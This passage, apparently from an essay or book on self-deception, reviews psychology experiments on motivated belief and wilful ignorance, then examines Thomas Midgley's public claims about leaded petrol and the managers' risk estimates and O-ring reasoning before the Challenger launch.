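The evidence that a second answer key revives self-deception is much weaker. People who got a second key overpredicted by 0.47 on Test 4, and Chance and colleagues count this as self-deception returning. But in the first study, people who got no second key still overpredicted by 0.42 at the same stage, and Chance and colleagues count their self-deception as gone. The main difference is that the second study had more than twice as many people in the key group, which makes a gap of that size easier to distinguish from zero. A proper test would have randomly withheld the second key from half of that group.

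Two of the researchers on both papers, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that its journal retracted over fabricated data, and in 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure for research misconduct. This raises the question of how far to trust the answer-key data, although both deny fabricating anything and the answer-key papers are not among those in dispute. Other researchers have also found the effect. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 47 Chinese students judged which half of a rectangle contained more dots. Students who had seen hints on the first ten pictures expected to get 34 of the next 50 right, while the others expected to get 27. Both groups got about 20. In a second experiment, the groups' expectations no longer differed in this way when students received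 negative feedback after the first test.

The test-takers all learned how they had really done within minutes. Someone who sells a new sweetener may wait years for a result that shows, as the second test did, whether their confidence was justified. In the meantime, they can collect recognition like the certificates.

### Cold water and a healthy heart

In an older experiment, people could produce the flattering evidence themselves. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. The students thought the research was about the psychology and medicine of athletics, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). Before the second immersion, some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and others were told that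 such people tolerate it worse. On average, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was linked to a long life.

Keeping an arm in cold water does nothing for the heart, and doing it on purpose isn't evidence of a healthy one, just as a dieter doesn't learn her weight by leaning on the wall while she stands on the scales. The students could take comfort from the result only if they thought they hadn't tried to produce it. Most did think so, or said they did. Exploring Your Mind reports that 29 of the 38 denied trying, and that 60% of these believed they had a healthy heart. Of the nine who admitted trying, about 20% believed the same, according to Dinámicas Grupales. An account by the Stanford University News Service also says that most denied any conscious effort.

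Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to change their tolerance while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that the students had a motive and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need to assume the unconscious belief. He thinks a student's wish for a healthy heart, and her belief that holding out was a sign of one, are enough to explain why she kept her arm in the water. The same wish could make her overlook signs that she was trying, such as how much it hurt. Most people also assume that they can't control their pain threshold, so "I just found it easier this time" would have seemed reasonable.

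A wish may not be needed to explain her denial. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people often cannot observe what has influenced them, and instead report whatever cause seems plausible. If that is right, many of the 29 would have explained their behavior wrongly even with nothing at stake. Others may have been too embarrassed to admit what they did. The comparison with those who did admit it rests on only nine people.

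Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman asked about effort more directly in a later version of the experiment, reported in *Effort denial in self-deception*. They led women to think that pain tolerance predicted the future quality of their skin. The women changed how much pain they tolerated in the direction that predicted better skin, but their ratings of their own effort implied a change in the opposite direction. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that a person is really unsure how much of her endurance comes from trying and how much from the pain being bearable, and that she divides the credit in whatever way suits her.

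This explanation implies that denial should be harder when there is less uncertainty. Liu and colleagues describe a computer task that Sloman and colleagues used to test this in 2010. People were told that either fast movers or slow movers tend to be more intelligent, and then moved a cursor to a dot. When the computer gave only vague feedback on speed, those told that fast movers were more intelligent moved faster than the other group, and everyone denied that the information had affected them. When the feedback was exact, the difference disappeared. If people are willing to measure precisely, doing so may protect them from this kind of self-deception better than good intentions do.

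### A search for two beliefs at once

The most direct attempt to find a belief hidden from the person who holds it was Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim's *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon* (1979). They would call someone self-deceived only if she held two contradictory beliefs at the same time, was unaware of one of them, and had a motive for being unaware of it.

Gur and Sackeim tested this with recorded voices, since many people dislike hearing their own. Sixty students listened to recordings and said whether each voice was theirs, while instruments measured the electrical conductivity of their skin, which rises with sweating. Students who failed to recognise their own voice still tended to show the skin response that normally goes with recognising it. Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of a conflicting one.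 In a second experiment, they had another 60 students experience either success or failure before listening. Students who had failed were more likely to miss their own voice, and those who had succeeded were more likely to claim someone else's.

The second experiment is good evidence that feelings about oneself affect the mistakes, because Gur and Sackeim manipulated those feelings. The evidence that people hold two conflicting beliefs is much weaker. Mele objects that the body may react to a familiar sound before the person has formed any belief about it, conscious or otherwise. The psychologists Douglas and Gibbins found similar responses when people misidentified the voices of acquaintances. A student might therefore believe that the voice is not hers and also sense, without contradiction, that she has heard it somewhere. In *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), Douglas and Gibbins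 repeated that the data could be explained without self-deception. By 1988 Sackeim had conceded that the skin response might not show belief.

Sackeim and Gur still defended the general idea. In a reply published alongside Mele's article, they objected that if only a person's own report counts as evidence of belief, nobody could test for a belief she is unable to report. They also asked how anyone could turn away from threatening information without first recognising, at some level, that it was threatening. The first objection is fair, and it applies to every experiment on unconscious belief. The second proves less than they wanted, because a suspicion is enough to make information threatening, as it was for the student who hurried away from her biology teacher.

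More recent work suggests that the skin response is an even poorer guide to what someone believes. In *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues, 2026), 32 people solved puzzles and then received random feedback that they were certainly, or only probably, among the best or the worst. Whatever the feedback, they had to tell a supposed lie-detection expert that they were among the best. Their skin responses were strongest when they had been told they were certainly among the worst, weakest when they had been told they were certainly among the best, and in between when the feedback was uncertain. A raised reading could therefore mean that a person secretly knows the truth, or only that she has doubts.

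### Choosing not to find out

Wilful ignorance is easier to observe than an unconscious belief, because an experimenter can offer someone a fact and see whether she looks at it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang ran such an experiment in 2007. In the ordinary version, each student chose between two options: $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split.

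In the other version, the student still chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but she didn't know what the stranger would get. There was a 50% chance that the stranger's payments were the same as before, and a 50% chance that they were swapped, so that taking the $6 was also better for the stranger. She could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 students, 14 didn't click. When the payments were the same as before, only 6 of 16 students chose the equal split.

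If all the students who split the money in the ordinary version had cared mainly about the stranger, their counterparts should have clicked and then split it too. Many people apparently want to avoid knowingly taking money from a stranger, and not finding out makes that easier.

The experiment was small, and laziness or inattention may explain why some students didn't click. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that ignorance was much less common when people had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing. But the pattern has held up in many repetitions. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of experiments of this type, which had 6,531 participants in total. They found that 40% avoided the information, and that generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when everyone was informed.

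These people didn't deceive themselves. A student who left the button alone knew there was an even chance she was costing the stranger $4, and could have said so if asked. The head of safety was in the same position when she turned down the two-year feeding study.

### Whether self-deception pays

The answer-key group lost money because they overestimated their own ability. If Trivers's hypothesis is right, this overconfidence should have benefited them elsewhere by making them more convincing to other people.

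Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, looked for such a gain among 73 first-year students at two London universities. After their first tutorial, when hardly any of them knew each other, the students privately predicted their own and each other's marks on the next assignment, earning £1 for each correct prediction. Those who overrated themselves also tended to be overrated by their classmates. The correlation was 0.31 for marks and 0.42 for rank in the group, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the relationship was no weaker six weeks later.

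The paper's title claims more than the study showed. Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception as the gap between a student's predicted mark and her actual one, so a student who knew the subject well, expected a high mark and then wrote a bad essay counts as self-deceived. Classmates who expected her to do well after hearing her talk sensibly in the tutorial count as deceived too. The study also didn't vary students' confidence, so something else, such as talking a lot, could have raised both their own predictions and their classmates'.

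Megan Smith, Trivers and William von Hippel tested the hypothesis more directly in 2017. They paid about 300 people online to write persuasively about a man called Mark after watching short videos of him. Some had to make him seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and others could describe him as they found him. They could stop watching at any time. People assigned to praise Mark stopped sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well, and people assigned to criticize him stopped sooner if the early videos showed him behaving badly. Their own opinions of Mark moved toward the position they were assigned, and people with more favorable opinions wrote more convincing praise.

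The payment scheme clearly influenced how people gathered evidence, but it is less clear that believing their own arguments made them more persuasive. Someone who has watched only the flattering videos has plenty of good material, and might write a good essay from it whatever she privately thinks. The same doubt applies to the debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side and who scored slightly higher.

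To separate the two, an experimenter has to change people's confidence without changing what they have to say. Schwardmann and van der Weele, who also worked on the debating study, did this in two experiments with 688 participants, published in 2019. People took a difficult test, and half of them learned that they could earn money by convincing someone face to face that they had done well. That half became more overconfident in their private estimates. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident by luck alone, and those participants were more persuasive. This is the best evidence so far for Trivers's hypothesis, though confidence people have talked themselves into may persuade less well than confidence that comes from an apparently real test result.

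Why belief should help is less certain. In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether belief spares people the mental effort of lying. They compared two groups of students. One group had seen an answer key and predicted their next score, and the other had the chance to lie about that score. The students who could lie rated their mental load at 62 out of 100, while the others rated theirs at 34. But the students who could lie also had to mark their own papers and add up the results, which itself takes effort.

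The benefit of self-deception may not last. According to the Yale Daily News, Norton found in an unpublished paper that salespeople who deceived themselves about their products sold more at first, but that sales suffered once customers discovered the truth. Self-deception helps people persuade but makes their predictions worse, which is a problem for a head of safety who speaks to the newspapers and has to do both.

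### How much people knew

Yale Daily News also notes that to strictly prove self-deception in the answer-key experiments, researchers would have to show that a student believed her score reflected her intelligence and also knew that she had cheated. None of these researchers has shown both in the same person. Paying people for accurate predictions shows only that they probably believed their own predictions.

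These experiments support the claims that people can be sincerely wrong about why they did well, and that many say a wish had no effect on them when it did. There is no good evidence that people usually also know the truth somewhere in their minds. The experiments can't rule that out, because every proposed sign of a hidden belief could also be a sign of suspicion. But psychology has not yet provided enough support for saying of people in an industry that "deep down they know".

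The same person may also notice some of their own bias and miss the rest. Mackinger and Jonas (2012), in *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions*, rewarded some participants acting as advisers for recommending a particular option to a client. These advisers recommended it more often and passed on a slanted selection of the facts, which they could hardly have done without noticing. They also remembered the facts against that option less well than unrewarded advisers did, and they probably didn't notice this. When the researchers made advisers feel more accountable for their advice, the reward distorted both what they passed on and what they remembered even more. Such an adviser might later truthfully tell a client that she had told him everything she could remember.

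## Thomas Midgley and leaded petrol

The American engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that a lead compound stops car engines from knocking. The compound poisoned him, and he later told the public that leaded petrol was safe. In 1991 the General Motors Institute, a college in Michigan, released about 40 file drawers of papers from his office, so anyone can now compare his private letters with his public statements.

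### From the laboratory to the petrol pump

An engine uses fuel more efficiently if it compresses the fuel and air more before the spark. With the petrol of 1920, high compression caused a knock that could damage the engine. Midgley and his boss at General Motors, Charles Kettering, knew they could prevent this by replacing a large share of the petrol with alcohol or benzene. They also hoped to find a chemical that would work in trace amounts. On December 9, 1921, they tried tetraethyl lead in a test engine and the knock disappeared, even with one part of the compound to a thousand parts of petrol.

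The historian Bill Kovarik (1994) reports in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that four leading experts wrote to Midgley in 1922 to warn him about the compound. One of them, Erich Krause in Potsdam, had worked on it for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned his superiors that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General raised the question of public health that December, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data. According to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, he still assured the Surgeon General that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

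By then Midgley and three others in the laboratory had digestive trouble, low body temperature and reduced blood pressure from handling the compound. In January 1923 he wrote that it had affected his lungs and that he had to stop work, and he went to Miami to recover. Leaded petrol went on sale on February 1, before he was well again.

Workers who made the concentrated fluid soon began to die. The first death at the chemical company du Pont was in September 1923, and two workers died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, in April 1924. So many du Pont workers hallucinated insects that they called their plant the House of Butterflies. In October 1924, five men died within days at a new Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey. The historians Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* that another 35 of the 49 workers there fell seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several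 states banned leaded petrol.

On October 30 Midgley faced reporters at Standard Oil's headquarters. According to Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands, dried them on a handkerchief, and held a bottle of the liquid under his nose for more than a minute. He washed his hands in it again for a reporter in Dayton the following May.

Later that month, the Surgeon General brought together more than 100 people from industry, labour, government and the universities. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he told them that no federal law would let his service stop the sale of tetraethyl lead even if it proved harmful. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had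 252 men examined in Dayton and Cincinnati, and in January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use over a longer time might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating.

For the next four decades, the companies, rather than the government, paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol's health effects. Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, did most of it. By the late 1930s, nearly 90% of American petrol contained lead. The United States began to phase out the lead in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre at that time to 3.6 by 1996.

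In 1924 and 1925, Midgley and the companies told the public that careless workers were to blame for the deaths, that diluted fuel was harmless, and that nothing else could prevent engine knock.

### Blaming the workers

Midgley told the October press conference that the injured men had not followed instructions. But the men at Bayway could hardly have followed them without breathing lead. For every batch, they opened the reaction vessel, which released concentrated fumes, and later scraped steaming lead sludge through a grate in the floor with shovels and boots. Du Pont engineers who visited in September 1924 were "greatly shocked", and Standard Oil's staff dismissed their warnings. This account comes from a history prepared in 1936 for an antitrust case by du Pont's lawyers, who had an interest in making Standard Oil look reckless. But General Motors' president, Alfred Sloan, wrote privately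 in November 1924 that his company had learned nothing from the accident that it hadn't known months earlier.

Some workers may have been careless. Kettering later testified that men at Dayton used to throw the fluid at each other because they "did not realize what they were working with". If so, somebody had failed to make them understand the danger. The county prosecutor at Bayway concluded that many of the men there had not known about it either, and the father of one of the men who died said the plant's doctors had told his son the work wouldn't hurt him.

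Midgley gave a different explanation in the Dayton interview, The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925). He blamed the Bayway deaths on ignorance of the compound's effects and added, "We know better now." Twelve days later, at the Surgeon General's conference, he blamed carelessness again. Ignorance is a poor excuse for him, because months before Bayway he had told a meeting of chemists that the compound caused hallucinations of persecution. At the October press conference he admitted, when reporters asked, that two men had died in Dayton and that doctors had watched more than 50 others for lead poisoning. He didn't mention that he had been a patient too. He may have sincerely thought that stricter discipline would have saved lives, but he knew too much to believe that carelessness was the whole explanation.

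### The fluid and the exhaust

The Nation's *The Secret History of Lead* (2000) says that the makers of leaded petrol knew of its severe health hazards. They certainly knew that the concentrated fluid could kill, but whether they expected exhaust to harm the public is a separate question. Time's *Tetraethyl Lead* made this distinction when the Bayway workers died, pointing out that the men had handled a fluid a thousand times more concentrated than the fuel on sale.

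Even Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the leading critic of leaded petrol, at first confused it with the undiluted lead fluid added to it. He told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could poison passers-by and drive them mad. General Motors had told him in 1922 that it planned to put the undiluted fluid in a second tank in every car. Within days of his newspaper comments, he corrected himself and made a better objection, that lead dust from exhaust would slowly poison people in cities.

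Midgley was as reassuring about exhaust in private as he was in public. In a letter from Miami, he told an oil company engineer that poisoning the public was "almost impossible", because leaded petrol stings and nobody would keep getting it on their hands. He added that the exhaust didn't contain enough lead to worry about, though "fanatical health cranks" might bring about legislation. Midgley needed oil companies to sell his additive, so this letter is weaker evidence of his sincerity than it looks. In December 1922 he warned a Cornell chemist who was doing analyses for him that some of the chemist's men might get painter's colic, a symptom of lead poisoning, but said this was "nothing to worry about as several of our boys have it." That letter is better evidence, because someone trying to hide a danger is unlikely to have volunteered this. He seems to have regarded mild lead poisoning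 as an ordinary nuisance of the job.

Midgley also argued that the body got rid of lead as well as absorbing it, so the balance between the two was what mattered. Frank Howard of Standard Oil recalled in 1960 that Midgley used to point out how much lead people already took in, for example from Dayton's city water. Howard said the argument had seemed so obvious at the time that it settled the problem. He was recalling events from 35 years earlier, in a business he had helped to build, but Kehoe later based his research on the same argument.

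The argument depended on how much lead traffic would add, which nobody knew. In May 1925, more than two years after sales began, Midgley told The World's reporter that exhaust posed no danger, but also that the company had not tested its effects in the streets. He relied instead on experience, which he thought was better than any laboratory test. Drivers had bought perhaps 300 million gallons from 20,000 filling stations, and a check had found no station or garage worker who had become ill. This was reasonable evidence against sudden poisoning of the kind seen at Bayway, but it could not have revealed the slow poisoning that Henderson feared. He told the conference that the harm would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

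General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust, starting in the autumn of 1923. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation was asking for the right to approve the results before publication, which it received. This looks more like preparation for concealment than wilful ignorance, since the companies would have learned the results even if they kept them from the public. The clearest case of wilful ignorance was in the government. In June 1923 A. C. Fieldner, a chemist at the Bureau, had advised against investigating at all, partly because either result could damage the Bureau's relations with the petrol and motor industries.

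The Bureau's report in October 1924 found the danger to the public "seemingly remote". Scientists at Harvard objected that its researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, whose work the Ethyl Corporation funded, got more worrying results with the diluted fuel. In one experiment, all two dozen rats he exposed to its vapour died, and others survived a gentler exposure but had absorbed lead.

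Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and undisclosed consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, wrote an unsigned journal editorial that supported claims of the fuel's "complete safety". This led readers to believe there was no risk, though he privately thought there was one worth taking. In a letter, he said he could quite agree with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. He didn't need to deceive himself to hold that view.

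Midgley had financial and professional reasons to want leaded exhaust to be safe. In March 1923 he wrote to Kettering that they could count on at least 20% of the country's petrol sales, at three cents gross per gallon. Americans bought about eight billion gallons a year, so that share would have brought in about $48 million a year before costs. He had also just won a medal for his work on the additive. He judged the critics' evidence much more harshly than his own, as one would expect from motivated reasoning.

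But people without his stake also thought the evidence too weak for a ban, including the president of the American Public Health Association and the Surgeon General's committee. Their judgment wasn't entirely independent of the Ethyl Corporation, because one committee member used a company test to estimate the lead in street air. In that test, 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, and Kovarik argues that the company's chemist must have known that lead builds up there only at first. Still, if experts with nothing to gain could accept the reassuring view, Midgley might have held it even without a fortune at stake. He probably believed that exhaust was harmless, but the record doesn't show whether he believed it because he wanted it to be true. It is harder to call him merely unlucky, since critics had predicted slow poisoning and he had not tested for it.

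### "The only material available"

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, so far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" that could solve the problem of knock. His own files contradict this:

- In February 1920 he had applied for a patent on a blend of alcohol and petrol meant to prevent knock. The patent office granted it in 1926, so the application was still pending when he gave the speech.
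- In October 1921 he drove a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol. He told the meeting that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages".
- In May 1922, five months after the discovery of tetraethyl lead, he wrote to Kettering that alcohol was "unquestionably" the fuel of the future.
- In March 1923, two weeks after his letter about profits, he advised Navy fliers planning to cross the Pacific not to use leaded fuel, because it still caused trouble with spark plugs and valves. He suggested a blend of petrol, benzene and alcohol.

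Kettering had found another candidate. In Germany in November 1924, a month after Bayway, he tested an additive that turned out to be iron carbonyl, and drafted an excited telegram home calling it cheap and "non-poisonous". Yet when Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on lead poisoning, told him at the May conference that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol, he offered her twice her salary to name one. T. A. Boyd, a colleague of Kettering's, recorded the exchange in a memoir.

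The alternatives had drawbacks. Iron carbonyl left deposits on spark plugs, and Kettering suspected that it wore out engines, though its German makers denied this and sold it in Europe from 1926. A 1919 du Pont study found that replacing all petrol with alcohol would take 50 to 60% of the country's grain and sugar crops. By the same figures, a blend with 20 to 30% alcohol would have needed roughly 10 to 18%. Prohibition made alcohol awkward to produce and even to experiment with. Midgley could have argued honestly that lead was the cheapest and most convenient option ready for sale. Kettering came closer to this at the conference when he said that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knock, but the great bulk of ordinary petrol did not.

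Midgley left out that qualification. Of everything he told the public, this looks most like a lie. He can't have been honestly mistaken about the existence of fuels that he had tested, recommended and tried to patent. It also seems unlikely that he talked himself into it, as debaters do with the side they are assigned, because their beliefs shifted only modestly and he would have had to forget years of his own work.

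### What washing his hands proved

Writers often conflate Midgley's two demonstrations. The BBC, for example, reports that he said at the October 1924 press conference that he was "not taking any chance whatever", and wouldn't be even if he washed in the fluid every day. He said this in Dayton in May 1925. The BBC also describes him as only recently back from Florida at the time of the press conference, but he had gone there to recover early in 1923.

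Someone's willingness to expose himself to a product is good evidence that he believes it safe if he would have refused had he feared it. Midgley could have feared the fluid and still washed his hands in it once. In October he had blamed poisonings at another plant on "constant absorption of the fluid by their hands and arms", so on his own account a quick wash carried little risk. He also had a reason to take that risk, because a very profitable business depended on the impression he made. Suppose there was a 90% chance that he would give this demonstration if he thought the fluid safe, and a 60% chance if he thought repeated contact dangerous. An observer who was 50% confident beforehand that Midgley thought it safe should be only 60% confident after watching him.

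His remark about doing it every day is harder to believe. He had told chemists that dipping a finger in the fluid caused insomnia and loss of appetite, and in the same Dayton interview he said he fired any worker who spilled it on himself. Perhaps he saw a difference between a wash he wiped off at once and a splash that soaked into a man's clothes. Kovarik suspects, though nobody can now test it, that the liquid in October was really glycerine, because Midgley knew better than to pour tetraethyl lead over his hands.

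Midgley's public demonstration involved a minute's contact with pure tetraethyl lead, so it did not address the public's worry about the effects of breathing exhaust over many years. His behaviour in private is better evidence of what he believed. He handled the compound routinely in 1922, and when an accident left lead fragments in his eyes, he washed his eyes with mercury to dissolve the lead. He seems to have been reckless with his own health as well as other people's, which makes it more believable that he sincerely underestimated the danger to the public.

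### How historians read the case

Rosner and Markowitz (1985) attribute the controversy mainly to industry's power over science. They document how the companies controlled the Bureau of Mines study and habitually blamed workers, but they are equally interested in the experts who thought themselves objective. These experts agreed to a short study that could not detect slow poisoning, because a longer one would have disrupted an economy that depended on the car. On this reading, many people could have helped cause the harm without lying.

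Kovarik puts more weight on deceit. He criticises other historians, including Rosner and Markowitz, for accepting that the modern car needed lead, which he thinks the companies' own files disprove. In The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, he writes that Midgley "falsely insisted" that leaded petrol was the only way to make fuel more powerful. Kovarik is right about that, but it doesn't show that Midgley was also lying about exhaust. In the BBC's account, Tim Harford allows that Midgley may have believed his own spin about washing his hands every day.

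No public archive has Midgley's laboratory notebooks, the company's reports on its workers' health, or the thousands of documents that his staff called the "Lead Diary". These papers might settle what he thought about exhaust.

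## The space shuttle Challenger: two estimates of the same risk

Midgley's surviving papers don't settle what he thought about exhaust, but the people who ran the American space shuttle left a much fuller record of their views on one rubber seal. The seal failed on January 28, 1986, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned the managers and engineers and published their testimony and memos.

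The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. People in the programme put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight at between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and NASA managers gave the lowest. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

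### Which estimate was closer

The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two were lost, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, which is about 1 in 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

NASA later used what its analysts had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate the risk at earlier milestones, a method it describes in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. According to collectSPACE, the analysis put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's last. If these figures are right, the programme had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, so either it was very lucky or the analysis overstates the danger. If the analysis is even roughly right,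 the engineers were too optimistic as well. A low estimate therefore does not by itself show that a manager's wishes influenced it.

Engineers did not all disagree with managers to the same extent. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman found that NASA management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

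The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had estimated the risk from the boosters using the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought mature designs might achieve 1 in 50, or a little below 1 in 100 with great care. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. In a 1985 safety analysis for flights carrying plutonium, they wrote that with people on board "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

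The shuttle's record of 24 safe flights could not have justified the managers' confidence. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% at the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% at the managers' 1 in 100,000. The record was therefore only slightly better evidence for the managers' figure than for the engineers'.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and didn't choose between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding NASA, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The history of the seal shows more clearly how people who had seen the evidence of danger could still think a flight was safe.

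### How damage became a safety margin

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and the designers expected putty to keep all the hot gas away from them.

The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* traces how that expectation changed. In 1977 Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, filled a case with water under pressure and found that the joint bent open when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the bending would cause serious trouble, and the design stayed the same.

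On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the main rings by 0.053 inches. A year later, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had bent open, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its requirement for a backup. The managers involved still thought the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

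When gas damaged the rings again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could never remove more than 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall concluded from this margin of about 5% that the damage was no reason to hold up launches. In later tests, a ring could lose up to 0.125 inches and still seal.

The calculation failed in 1985. After a flight that April, engineers opened a joint at one booster's nozzle and found that the main ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Only the backup ring, itself damaged, had held the gas. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", meaning no shuttle should fly until the problem was dealt with. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's.

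Mulloy's explanation was that the limit of 0.090 inches applied only to a ring that sealed. He thought this ring had been faulty from the start but had passed its leak test because the putty hid the gap. Technicians could catch such faults by testing the joints with air at a higher pressure, which would blow through the putty, but this left holes through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. As Marshall raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could cause damage and accepted this in order to find bad seals. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, asked Mulloy why he still trusted the calculation for the other joints when it had failed for this one. He answered that the higher pressure guaranteed that the ring could seal.

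By the time of Challenger's last flight, officials were claiming a "safety factor of three", because erosion had gone only a third as deep as a ring could withstand. Feynman objected that they had misunderstood the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three is built to bear three times the expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. The rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

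The number itself was also doubtful. The worst erosion of a ring between segments was 0.053 inches, and 0.125 is only 2.4 times that. The predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches came from a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what the curve predicted. With the same error, a ring could lose 0.180 inches, more than it had survived in any test.

Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. Originally, an engine part could run for half as long as two test samples had run without failing. Inspectors had found cracks in one set of blades after 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the new limit. Officials called this cautious because one engine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, though two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. They also argued that a crack was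 not a failure until the blade broke.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch the next morning. The seals had never been colder than 53 degrees on any earlier flight. Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah were alarmed, and that evening they held a telephone conference with managers at Marshall in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the conference from the testimony of people on both sides.

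Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to fill the gap in time. He compared using it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the flight at 53 degrees a year earlier, he had found soot behind the main rings, which meant that gas had got past them. In a bench test, a ring at 100 degrees stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53 degrees or warmer.

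Mulloy and his colleagues had real objections. Gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. Thiokol had fired motors on the ground at temperatures as low as 40 degrees without damaging the seals, and in two other tests a ring had sealed at 30 degrees. The tests were weaker evidence than they looked, because workers had smoothed the putty before the ground firings and the tests at 30 degrees did not use a real joint. But Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when the managers asked him to.

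He had better evidence than he realised. The participants compared temperatures only among the flights that had damaged rings, and saw no clear pattern. The pattern is obvious when the flights without damage are included. Excluding the nozzle joints, all four flights at 63 degrees or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. The four cold flights all came after Marshall had raised the pressure of the leak test, which might have explained the damage. But among the 15 flights after that change, all four cold flights had damaged rings, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of a split that extreme would be about 1 in 90.

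According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the statistician Edward Tufte thought that showing all the flights would probably have changed the decision to launch. Nobody did so, which looks like a sincere error. A wish to launch can't explain it, because the engineers who most wanted to stop the launch also left flights out.

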